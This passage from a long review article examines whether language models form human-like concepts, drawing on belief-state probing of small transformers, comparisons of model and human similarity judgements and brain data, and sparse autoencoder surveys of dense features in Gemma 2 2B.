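| 1, 0 | 1/2 the fixed 0, 1/2 the fixed 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A predictor that merged these three cases would lose nothing on the next token and would do worse on the one after it.

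### Belief states inside small transformers

To find out whether transformers learn such beliefs, Shai and colleagues trained small ones on tokens generated by machines they had designed. They then computed the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear regression to predict it from the model's internal vectors.

One test used Mess3, a machine with three hidden states that writes the tokens A, B and C. A belief about which state the machine is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The ideal beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found the same fractal in a two-dimensional plane within the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream.

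To check whether a regression with 64 input variables could fit almost any shape, Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs. The regression then sent every point to the middle of the triangle. With the original belief states, it still recovered the fractal when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern emerged gradually during training.

The second machine, RRXOR, generates two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the predictor has to remember it to get the third one right. An ideal predictor of this machine has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next bit.

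Distances between the transformer's internal representations closely followed distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with only 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. If the transformer had represented only its next prediction, belief states that give the same prediction should have shared a representation.

Training on the next token can produce this result because the model uses what it computed at earlier tokens to predict later ones. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that the training signal flows back through the attention connections and adjusts the earlier computation to be useful for those later predictions.

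Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states for RRXOR by regression from the final layer or any other single layer. The regression worked only when they joined the vectors from all the layers. Liu and colleagues' theorem applies only to the final layer, so it would not cover beliefs stored this way.

The regression is only a probe, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the transformers update their beliefs by anything like the formula. Good prediction also does not require the linear arrangement they found. Another researcher set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved RRXOR perfectly without that arrangement.

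### From artificial machines to natural language

As with Liu and colleagues' latent variables, many different hidden machines can produce the same tokens. But the tokens do determine which contexts an ideal predictor must keep apart. It must separate two contexts if they imply different probabilities for anything later in the text, and it can merge them otherwise.

This test doesn't use human categories. If two letters have the same wording but one has two spaces after every full stop, most readers would treat them as the same letter. An ideal predictor has to distinguish them because the double spaces will probably continue. The test also limits the weak claim, since a predictor doesn't need a distinction that matters to writers but never affects what they write.

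Real language models are far from ideal predictors. The machines in the experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while a language model may have more than 50,000 tokens. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model would have to compress it. They leave open what the compression would keep. If Kulveit is right about limited resources, a model should keep whatever improves prediction most relative to the capacity it uses. That would favour many everyday categories, but also regularities that are easy to represent, such as double spacing.

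The theory is also much harder to check on natural language, because nobody can compute the correct belief state for a page of English, so the evidence is indirect. Shai and colleagues point to *Future Lens* (2023), which found that a single internal state of a model trained on natural language carries information about several upcoming tokens. For tokens further ahead, the information was clearest in the middle layers. This fits a model that spreads its belief state across layers, as the RRXOR transformer did. But a model could encode information about a few upcoming tokens without tracking anything close to a full belief state.

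### Is a belief about the source a human concept?

Shai and colleagues suggest treating each user in the training data as a separate component of the source. A model would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in. Someone reading an anonymous letter may similarly infer that the writer is a lawyer or a teenager, or that the writer is angry. English has words for all of these.

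A model might give a probability of 2/3 to "lawyer" and 1/3 to "estate agent". There is no word for that mixture, but it doesn't seem to be a new concept. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has flu and possibly has malaria needs only the concepts of flu, malaria and likelihood. The fractal in the Mess3 experiment is a map of such mixtures, so an equally intricate pattern in a language model would not by itself refute the strong claim. Refuting it would require showing that the model assigns probability to some possibilities for which people have no concept.

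Many possible sources of text are not people, or are aspects of people that we rarely consider. *Implications Of Predicting The Next Token* gives the example of keyboards. A writer who types "wss" for "was" is probably using the common QWERTY layout, where "a" and "s" are neighbours, rather than Dvorak, where they are at opposite ends of the same row. After that slip, a good predictor should assign more probability to other slips between neighbouring QWERTY keys, such as "n" for "m". "Keyboard layout" is an ordinary phrase, but a feature that combined the layout with its likely typing errors would take a sentence to describe.

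The same post considers text that earlier language models wrote. As this text becomes more common in training data, recognising it becomes more useful to a new model, which may be able to use its own way of producing text to predict what comes next. A person can recognise machine-written prose by a few habits of style, but a model that predicted text this way could be relying on regularities that no human reader has noticed. These would be much better candidates for features that humans have not described than a guess that the author is a lawyer.

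## Comparisons with human judgements of similarity and category

Psychologists have long studied concepts by asking people which things are alike and which belong together. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions or measure distances between its internal vectors. Comparing the resulting similarities with people's is the most direct test of the structural claim.

### How the comparisons work

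In the odd-one-out task, a person or a model gets three items and picks the one least like the other two. *VICE* (2022), a paper on analysing such choices, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The third item sets the context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together if the third item is a table, since both are food. If the third item is wine, milk may go with it instead.

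Many of these studies take their items from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects. The objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so researchers test only a sample. The largest collection of human judgements contains 4.7 million, from 12,340 people who looked at photographs of the objects. An algorithm then gives each object weights on a few dozen dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "red", and adjusts the weights until they predict people's choices well.

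Representational similarity analysis starts from two tables that list the similarity of every pair of items, one for people and one for the model, and correlates them. Here is an invented example with four nouns:

| Pair | People's rating, 0 to 10 (rank) | Similarity of the model's vectors (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 9 (1) | 0.60 (3) |
| sofa, chair | 8 (2) | 0.80 (1) |
| dog, sofa | 3 (3) | 0.70 (2) |
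| dog, chair | 2 (4) | 0.50 (4) |
| wolf, sofa | 1 (5) | 0.20 (5) |
| wolf, chair | 0 (6) | 0.10 (6) |

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, uses only the ranks, so it doesn't matter that the two scales differ. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (4 + 1 + 1) / (6 × 35) = 0.83

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. So 0.83 is high, even though this model places dogs nearer to sofas than to wolves. The odd-one-out task would reveal this mistake, because given dog, wolf and sofa, people would set aside the sofa and the model would set aside the wolf. They would agree on the other three possible triplets, so the model would score 75%.

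People also disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can score. Suppose that for tomato, milk and wine, six people in ten pick the tomato as the odd one out, three pick the milk and one picks the wine. A model that always picks the tomato will match a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, which is the highest possible score. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives this maximum as about 67% for THINGS, where guessing would score 33%. The maximum depends on the items. In a similar task with 30 items, described in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people agreed 75% of the time. It also depends on whether responses are averaged. The mean of twenty people's ratings is much steadier than one person's, so the averages of two groups can correlate above 0.9 even if individuals often disagree.

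### Similarity among everyday objects

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models work out concepts from definitions, because a single word, such as "bat", can be ambiguous. They gave LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only on next-token prediction, examples of descriptions, each followed by the right word, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. They treated the vector from which the model produced the word as its representation of the concept.

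One test checked whether the model was only looking up descriptions by including an example that gave the description it was asked about a false label, such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. With more correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

The researchers then compared the vectors with human judgements. On SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation was 0.78. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.46. On the THINGS triplets, LLaMA3-70B's vectors predicted 52.4% of people's choices and FastText's predicted 43.5%, against a human ceiling of 67.7%. LLaMA3-70B's score was therefore a little more than halfway from chance to the ceiling. Its vectors did much better with broad categories. When the researchers assigned each object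 to the category with the nearest average vector, 90.6% of the assignments were correct.

The vectors also held information about particular properties. A cheetah, for example, is exceptionally fast for an animal but ordinary in size. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the median correlation between estimates from the vectors and people's ratings was 0.82.

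The model did worst on triplets where people had chosen by colour or texture. Part of its shortfall may be because people saw photographs, while the model was given only definitions.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put the same 4.7 million triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the names and descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The paper summarises each model's choices with 66 dimensions, the number already used for the human data. Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, which is a fairly loose standard for a match. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.85 for Gemini, but this measures how well the 66 dimensions reproduce Gemini's own judgements.

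People had dimensions for tubular shapes and for the colours red, white and black that the models lacked, while the models had separate dimensions for livestock, headwear and frozen treats. Du and colleagues point out that people can tell vegetables from nuts, even if a single food dimension covers both when they make their choices. The models' extra dimensions are finer divisions with ordinary names, so they aren't evidence against the strong claim.

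Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, measured similarity from the neurons inside models rather than from the models' answers. For a concept such as "cat", they compared 400 sentences containing the word with 1,000 sentences written for other concepts, and listed the neurons that helped distinguish the two sets. They then scored two concepts' similarity by how much their lists overlapped. In the largest of three Pythia models, which were also trained only on next-token prediction, this overlap correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.84 for agreement between people.

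The neurons also showed signs of a hierarchy. Of those that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" had in common, 42% were also on the list for "animal". Across ten categories this share ranged from 32% to 76%, compared with less than 15% in controls. But sentences about cats often mention dogs, so some of the overlap may reflect topics that go together rather than a shared idea of what these animals are.

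### Which parts of training matter

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 objects from THINGS. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They built a map of the objects from each model's answers, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to fit the human map as closely as possible. Each model's score is the share of variance in the human map that its fitted map explains.

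The strongest predictor of a good fit was instruction tuning, extra training in following requests. This makes the result hard to use as evidence about next-token prediction. Instruction tuning may change a model's concepts, or it may only make the model better at answering the question. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning drew members of the same category closer together on the map, but fewer careless answers would have the same effect.

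Wider internal layers and the ability to read longer texts also predicted a better fit. Training on images did not help, and seemed to lower the score slightly after controlling for other differences, though the sample included few models trained on images. The main results on instruction tuning also held for 213 emotion words. These findings are all correlational, since nobody trained a set of models that differed in only one respect.

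Among the most capable models, general ability was a poor predictor of fit to the human map. Several open models fitted it better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on a standard reasoning test. FastText, a far smaller model, also did notably well. A fair amount of the human arrangement of everyday objects therefore seems to be recoverable from simple facts about which words occur together, as the distributional argument predicts.

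### Comparisons with brain activity

A model's similarity judgements might match people's because it has learned how people answer questions about similarity. Brain recordings avoid this problem in the human data, since participants only need to look or listen.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues used fMRI recordings of blood flow in the brains of people looking at pictures of the THINGS objects. They fitted a regression for each small brain region to predict its activity from LLaMA3-70B's vectors. The predictions worked across much of the visual system, especially in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. In areas that handle early stages of vision, dimensions derived from people's similarity judgements explained activity that the model's vectors did not explain. The missing information was mainly about colour, followed by texture and shape.

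Du and colleagues compared their dimensions with brain activity in two ways. In representational similarity analysis, ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as dimensions from human judgements, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. With regression, ChatGPT's did 90% as well, and Gemini's nearly matched the human ones. Regression can reweight the dimensions, so it can succeed even if the original distances were wrong. The regression results show that the information is present, but the lower scores from similarity analysis bear more directly on the structural claim.

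Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, studied Mandarin speech. They recorded one person's brain activity while that person told eight stories, and the brain activity of 22 others while they listened. Separately, 20 people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten properties, including movement, time and emotion. Both the human and the model ratings helped predict a listener's brain activity from the speaker's, beyond what the sounds alone could explain. The human and model ratings differed most on emotion, how social a word is, and how strongly it suggests something alive.

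### Typicality and compression

People rate some members of a category as better examples of it than others. For example, they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, and a chair as more typical furniture than most other things in a house. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) used such ratings from three classic psychology studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 models.

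They first grouped each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groups. The average at each model's best layer was about 0.55. They then measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird". These similarities correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation was below 0.15. It was generally lower in the layers that separated the categories best than in the input layer.

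BERT, an older and much smaller model that learned by filling in missing words, did better on both tests, with 0.60 for categories and 0.38 for typicality. So the weak typicality result does not reflect a general limit on learning from text. It may come from next-token prediction, or from which part of these models the researchers examined.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference by compression. They score a way of grouping items by

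L = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity measures, in bits, how much an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items, it is log₂8 − log₂4 = 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each item has its own group. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and β sets the weight of distortion in L. A low L means that a few tight groups summarise the items well. The models' clusters consistently had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards efficient compression, while people keep more detail because it helps them reason flexibly.

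The distortion scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. Distortion depends on distances between vectors, and the clustering method searches for groups that make those distances small. People didn't form categories such as furniture to minimize these distances, so their categories predictably score worse. The typicality result doesn't depend on distortion, and is better evidence that human and model categories differ in their internal structure.

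### Abstract words

Concrete nouns may be the easiest case. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models on abstract words such as "justice" and "theory", which people understand partly through experience. "Art", for example, may bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

The researchers repeated a study in which people had listed the properties or situations a word brought to mind. They asked each model for four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, and had another language model sort the answers into four types: sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and verbal association. For each type, they checked whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model. The best model reached an average correlation of about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between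 groups of people.

All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer answers about feelings than people did. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. The people answered in German, while the models worked from English translations, which may have lowered agreement somewhat. But a second experiment, with different words and types of answer, found a similar gap: agreement was 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 between people.

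The gap nearly closed when the researchers instead had the models rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 properties, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models can apparently identify emotional words when asked, but emotion comes up less often in their free associations.

Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal activations of two Gemma models. For most of these properties, they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Increasing the activity of the best feature for social content raised the share of social answers by about 15 percentage points. Some features also responded to words that had little to do with the property.

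### Senses and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared existing human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, which were given the same instructions as the people. Some ratings were of general properties, such as how exciting or concrete a word is. Others were of how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body.

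The researchers compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between one person and another as the benchmark. Four models and seven general properties gave 28 comparisons, and in 16 of them the researchers found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

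They also combined each word's ratings into a vector and ran a similarity analysis. A rose and a plate of pasta may both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance also count. The models again matched people best on the general properties. OpenAI's models clearly matched people worst on movement.

One possible explanation is that people seldom write down how their bodies move. Anyone who has used a door handle knows what the hand does, so a writer has little reason to describe it. Training on images may fill some of the gaps. GPT-4 and Gemini trained on images as well as text, and their gains over GPT-3.5 and PaLM were larger for properties more closely linked to vision. The strength of this link explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains and 26% in Gemini's. The newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways, and the companies have published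 too little to separate the causes. Models given images can also come close to people on perceptual similarity. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) recovered the main dimensions of human perception from such models' similarity judgements.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies give different answers even on whether larger models are more like people.

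| Study | What it compared with people | Does size help? |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Vectors for objects inferred from definitions | Larger models infer the right word more often, which is indirect evidence |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Prompted choices about objects | Yes on its own (r = 0.45), but not after accounting for other differences |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Overlap of neurons | Yes from 70 million to 1 billion parameters (0.70 to 0.77), hardly at all up to 12 billion (0.79) |
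| Shani and colleagues | Vectors for categories and typicality | Less than the type of model does |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Freely listed properties of abstract words | No |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | Ratings of nouns on named properties | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Ratings of words in stories, and brain activity | Yes, but unevenly across properties |

Neither Du and colleagues nor Xu, Peng and colleagues tested model size separately from other differences between models. An earlier study, *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization*, found that bigger models organise concepts more like human-compiled databases of facts. These databases record public knowledge, such as that a dog is a mammal, so they contain little about typicality or associations.

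Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure similarity in the models. Fedzechkina and colleagues obtained a score of 0.79 from overlapping neurons, but only 0.25 from the final-layer vectors of single words in the same models. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) found that larger models matched human judgements of sentence similarity slightly less well than smaller ones, and suggests that larger models may keep more of the meaning in middle layers, which the test did not examine. A low score from internal vectors may therefore mean that the researchers measured the wrong part of the model, which is one reason for caution about the typicality results.

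Prompted answers carry the opposite risk, because a model can learn from text to say that robins are typical birds without organising its own concepts around robins. For Llama 3.1, Du and colleagues found almost the same match with people from prompted choices (0.51) as from internal vectors (0.49). For Qwen2-VL, a model that also takes images, they found 0.70 from choices and 0.42 from vectors, but the comparison is not fair because those vectors came only from the part of the model that processes images.

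Even among prompted answers, the result depends on the question asked, as the contrast between listing and rating properties shows. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* argued in 2023 that the structure of a model's concepts varies more from task to task than a person's does. The result also depends on the analysis. Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, had people and four models rate 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm and humour. Human and model ratings agreed closely, but the patterns of similarity between sentences did not, especially for idioms and recent slang. In three Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters, size made little difference to those patterns.

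The rest of the disagreement seems to be about the concepts themselves. Models do best with concrete nouns and broad categories, and worse with typicality, bodily experience and the feelings that abstract words evoke. This is good evidence for the weak claim for everyday objects. The structural claim holds for broad categories but only roughly within them.

### What a list of nouns can't reveal

Nearly all of these studies start from words that people already use. THINGS, for example, consists entirely of concrete English nouns that people can easily match to a picture. Tests built on these nouns can detect whether a model groups an aardvark with an anteater, but not whether it has a concept that people lack.

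A partial exception is that a model could group familiar objects in an unfamiliar way. Du and colleagues had people judge whether a single label could clearly explain each dimension. It could for 60 of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the 66 derived from people. Some of the dimensions that were hard to label may mix several ordinary properties.

Choices between objects like a suit, a flamingo and a car can't reveal features for things that aren't objects, such as token boundaries and line widths, because the choices don't depend on them.

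## Surveys of features found without labels chosen in advance

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without a list of concepts chosen in advance, so an entry can stand for anything that recurs in a model's internal vectors.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are best at finding concepts that researchers did not specify. They cite an evaluation on 113 tasks where the concept was known in advance, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used the autoencoders' dictionary entries did no better than classifiers that used the model's own vectors. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand, so an unknown concept may still be a familiar one, such as surprise.

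Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on a small one-layer transformer and found a feature that responds mainly to "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations such as "pone.0082392". The feature is active on 0.02% of tokens and makes the full stop after "pone" more likely. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for it, but it is easy to understand once found.

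### How the dictionary shapes what it finds

During training, the sparsity penalty applies to every active entry. An entry for bridges would go unpenalised in the vast majority of texts, while an entry for the distance from the start of a sentence would be penalised almost everywhere. The penalty therefore favours rare, topic-like features, though it doesn't exclude frequent ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a common form of the penalty depends only on the average frequency across the dictionary, so a few entries can be active constantly if the others are active very rarely.

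Common strings of tokens also take up much of a dictionary. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) argues that dictionaries are organised around the most frequent short sequences in the input. Single tokens activated all but 24% of the features it examined, and the remaining features had more interesting meanings.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that responded to every occurrence of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word that the tokenizer splits into " P" and "attern". This looked like a mistake, because the model had a simpler way to learn which tokens usually follow " P". In larger dictionaries, they found many " P" features, each active in a different context and with different effects on the next token. They concluded that the model had distinguished these contexts all along and that the small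 dictionary had merged them. Feature splitting is the term for one feature in a small dictionary becoming several more specific ones in a larger dictionary.

A feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose also split. In the small dictionary, it made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A larger dictionary had separate features for "the" in machine learning, where "dataset" may follow, and in abstract algebra, where "subgroup" may follow. Features can merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so the small dictionary isn't simply a summary of the large one.

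Splitting makes it hard to say whether two dictionaries contain the same feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, work through an idealised case. (An SAE latent is an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.) One measure of similarity compares the activity of two features, h₁ and h₂, over many tokens:

similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

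E stands for the average. If a feature splits into four equal parts, each part has a similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5 to the original, even though the four parts together cover the same tokens. With a hundred equal parts, the similarity falls to 0.1.

A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one is active, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for birds might not activate on "robin" because the robin feature already includes what the two have in common. The number of named features found therefore depends partly on which dictionary is used.

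### Are dense features by-products of training?

Most dictionaries contain some dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Many researchers suspected that these were by-products of training the autoencoder, because the passages that activate them often seem to have nothing in common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on the language model Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*.

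They took an autoencoder for layer 25, the model's last, and removed all the directions spanned by its dense features from the model's vectors. When they trained a new autoencoder on what remained, hardly any dense features appeared. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, and dense features still formed. The pattern was the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries.

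So dense features reflect something in the model, but an individual dense feature need not stand for a single thing. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders with different random starting points learn dense features that span the same space but differ individually. Smith and colleagues largely eliminated dense features, with little loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty on the square of each entry's frequency. They warn that this may only have split each dense feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

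Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A feature's activation can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The number of features therefore overstates the number of quantities they represent.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes dense features in a related kind of dictionary, which reproduces what a model's layers compute rather than the vectors themselves. The researchers found no such pairs there, so the pairing seems to depend on the method. They could plausibly interpret six of the ten densest features in a set of 30 million. Many dense features concerned tokenization or grammar, such as commas, line breaks and places where a sentence might end.

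### Six classes of dense feature

Sun and colleagues went on to sort the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automatic test for each.

**Position.** The researchers ran the model on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. For each dense feature, they correlated the model's state along the feature's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the passage. A feature counted as a position feature if any of these rank correlations had an absolute value above 0.4. Features for position in a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole passage occurred throughout the model. The paragraph features did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers had inserted for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraphs. The evidence is only correlational, but such features have an obvious use,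 since a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence goes on.

**Content words.** Sun and colleagues used 10,000 sentences with labelled parts of speech to check whether a token's part of speech predicted which dense features were active. Narrow categories such as verbs predicted this poorly. The researchers then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one group of "meaningful words", close to what linguists call content words. For many features in early layers, this group predicted activity with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If active and inactive tokens count equally, predictions based on the group are wrong about a fifth of the time. Since the researchers chose the group after narrower categories had failed, "content words" may describe these features less well than the familiar term suggests.

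**Current topic.** Some dense features in the middle layers stay active over long stretches of text, and their meaning seems to change from one text to another. A pair of opposite features in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

To test such pairs, the researchers had the model continue a text, first normally and then with its internal state pushed towards one feature or the other. A second language model judged whether each continuation was more like the earlier passages for one feature or those for the other. For several pairs, when the push changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction more than three-quarters of the time. The judge called 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text as the continuation, but 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

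Sun and colleagues suggest that these features bind to whatever the current topic is. If so, they work rather like "the former" and "the latter", which have a fixed role but refer to different things in different texts. The researchers accept that the features could instead represent some general property that nobody has managed to describe.

**Entropy of the output.** Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

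H = −Σ p ln p

Some directions in the final vector have almost no direct effect on the tokens' scores. The researchers looked for features with more than 20% of their input weight in the ten least effective directions. In layer 25, only 0.4% of all features met this standard, compared with 40% of dense features.

Such directions can still affect entropy, because the model rescales the final vector to a standard length before it computes the scores. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and puts one token 2 points ahead of its only rival, which gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the model adds a component of length 4 at right angles, in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores, the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5. Rescaling this to 3 shrinks the original part to three-fifths of its length, so the lead falls to 1.2 points and the probabilities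 become 77% and 23%. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.54.

Sun and colleagues deleted these features one pair at a time. Deleting some pairs changed the entropy much more than deleting random features did, and one pair had an especially large effect. Most of that effect disappeared when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as this mechanism predicts. This is stronger evidence than correlations, but other features in the class barely affected entropy and may do something else. The passages that activated these features revealed little about their role, so a survey based on reading passages would probably have missed it.

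**First letters.** Another class of features raises or lowers the probability of tokens that start with a particular letter. The researchers listed the 100 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, and counted the feature as a letter feature if at least 90% of either list began with the same character. They found 114 letter features in layer 25. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense features. One feature for R was active on 16% of tokens. Others were much rarer and more specific, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", which the researchers attribute to feature splitting. They identified these features from the weights alone and did not test how much the model depends on them.

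**Principal components.** The first principal component is the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. In each layer, one pair of dense features reconstructs most of this component. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't remove the pair in the layer the researchers tested. They could not generally say what these features stand for, so the label describes only their place in the geometry.

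The dense features shift from structure to meaning to output across the network's layers. Those in layers 0 to 4 span similar directions and mostly concern position and kinds of word. Layers 10 to 22 share a different set, which includes the topic features. The last few layers differ from both, and the number of dense features rises there as the letter and entropy features appear.

Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features. They chose the cutoffs themselves and worked mainly with one model and one dictionary per layer. Some features passed two tests. For instance, features that follow full stops tend to follow line breaks too, because the two often occur together in text.

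### Features for the input and features for the output

The letter features show why it can be hard to tell what a feature represents from the passages that activate it. For example, a feature may be active on "the", "a" and "my" because the next word is likely to begin with R. Some researchers therefore distinguish input features, which reflect what the model has just processed, from output features, which affect what it produces.

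Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma 2 models separately for their input and output roles. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens activating the feature that are on this list. For the output score, they raised the feature's activity after the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how probable the most likely token on the list became.

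Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When the researchers forced it to a high value, the model repeated "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and forcing it to a moderate value produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair. Input features dominated the first half of the network and output features the last third. Features in between scored low on both, perhaps because neither score can capture a property that isn't tied to particular tokens.

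A full description of a feature may need to cover both the text that activates it and its effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a feature that responds to text about business competition and promotes the idea of war in the output. Together, these suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In tests on several models, descriptions based on activating passages usually predicted a feature's inputs better than descriptions based on its output, which were better at predicting its effects. Combining the two generally worked best.

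Some features mainly affect where the model gets its information. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "cold", "ice" and "freezer", though this share depends on cutoffs that the researchers set by inspection. They also found features that strongly influence attention heads in the next layer, either by changing which tokens a given token attends to or by making later tokens attend to it. Deleting these features changed the attention they were supposed to influence far more than deleting matched control features did. People can understand a role such as "a token that later tokens should consult", but it describes the model's processing rather than anything in the text.

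Features that seem to represent the same concept can have different functions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to green and promote words for green, so a label based on ordinary examples would have been "green" for both. Suppressing one made a model answer "Red" when asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing the other had no effect on that answer, but it made the model give the code for blue when asked about green's numerical colour code.

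Labels can also make features sound more sophisticated than they are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined the features that ranked highest as candidate reasoning features. For 30% to 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and data, just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's total activity.

### What the three grades mean for the strong claim

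The dense features of Gemma 2 2B fall into all three grades.

| Features | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | Named | Linguists have a term for the group, though the match is rough |
| Position | Describable | "Sentence" and "paragraph" are ordinary words, but a running distance takes a phrase |
| First letter of the next token | Describable | The rule is simple to state |
| Current topic | Describable, if Sun and colleagues are right | The role is constant but the subject changes |
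| Entropy of the output | Some describable, some undescribed | Only some of them clearly affect entropy |
| First principal component | Undescribed | Its direction is known but its meaning isn't |
| More than half of all dense features | Undescribed | None of the explanations fits |

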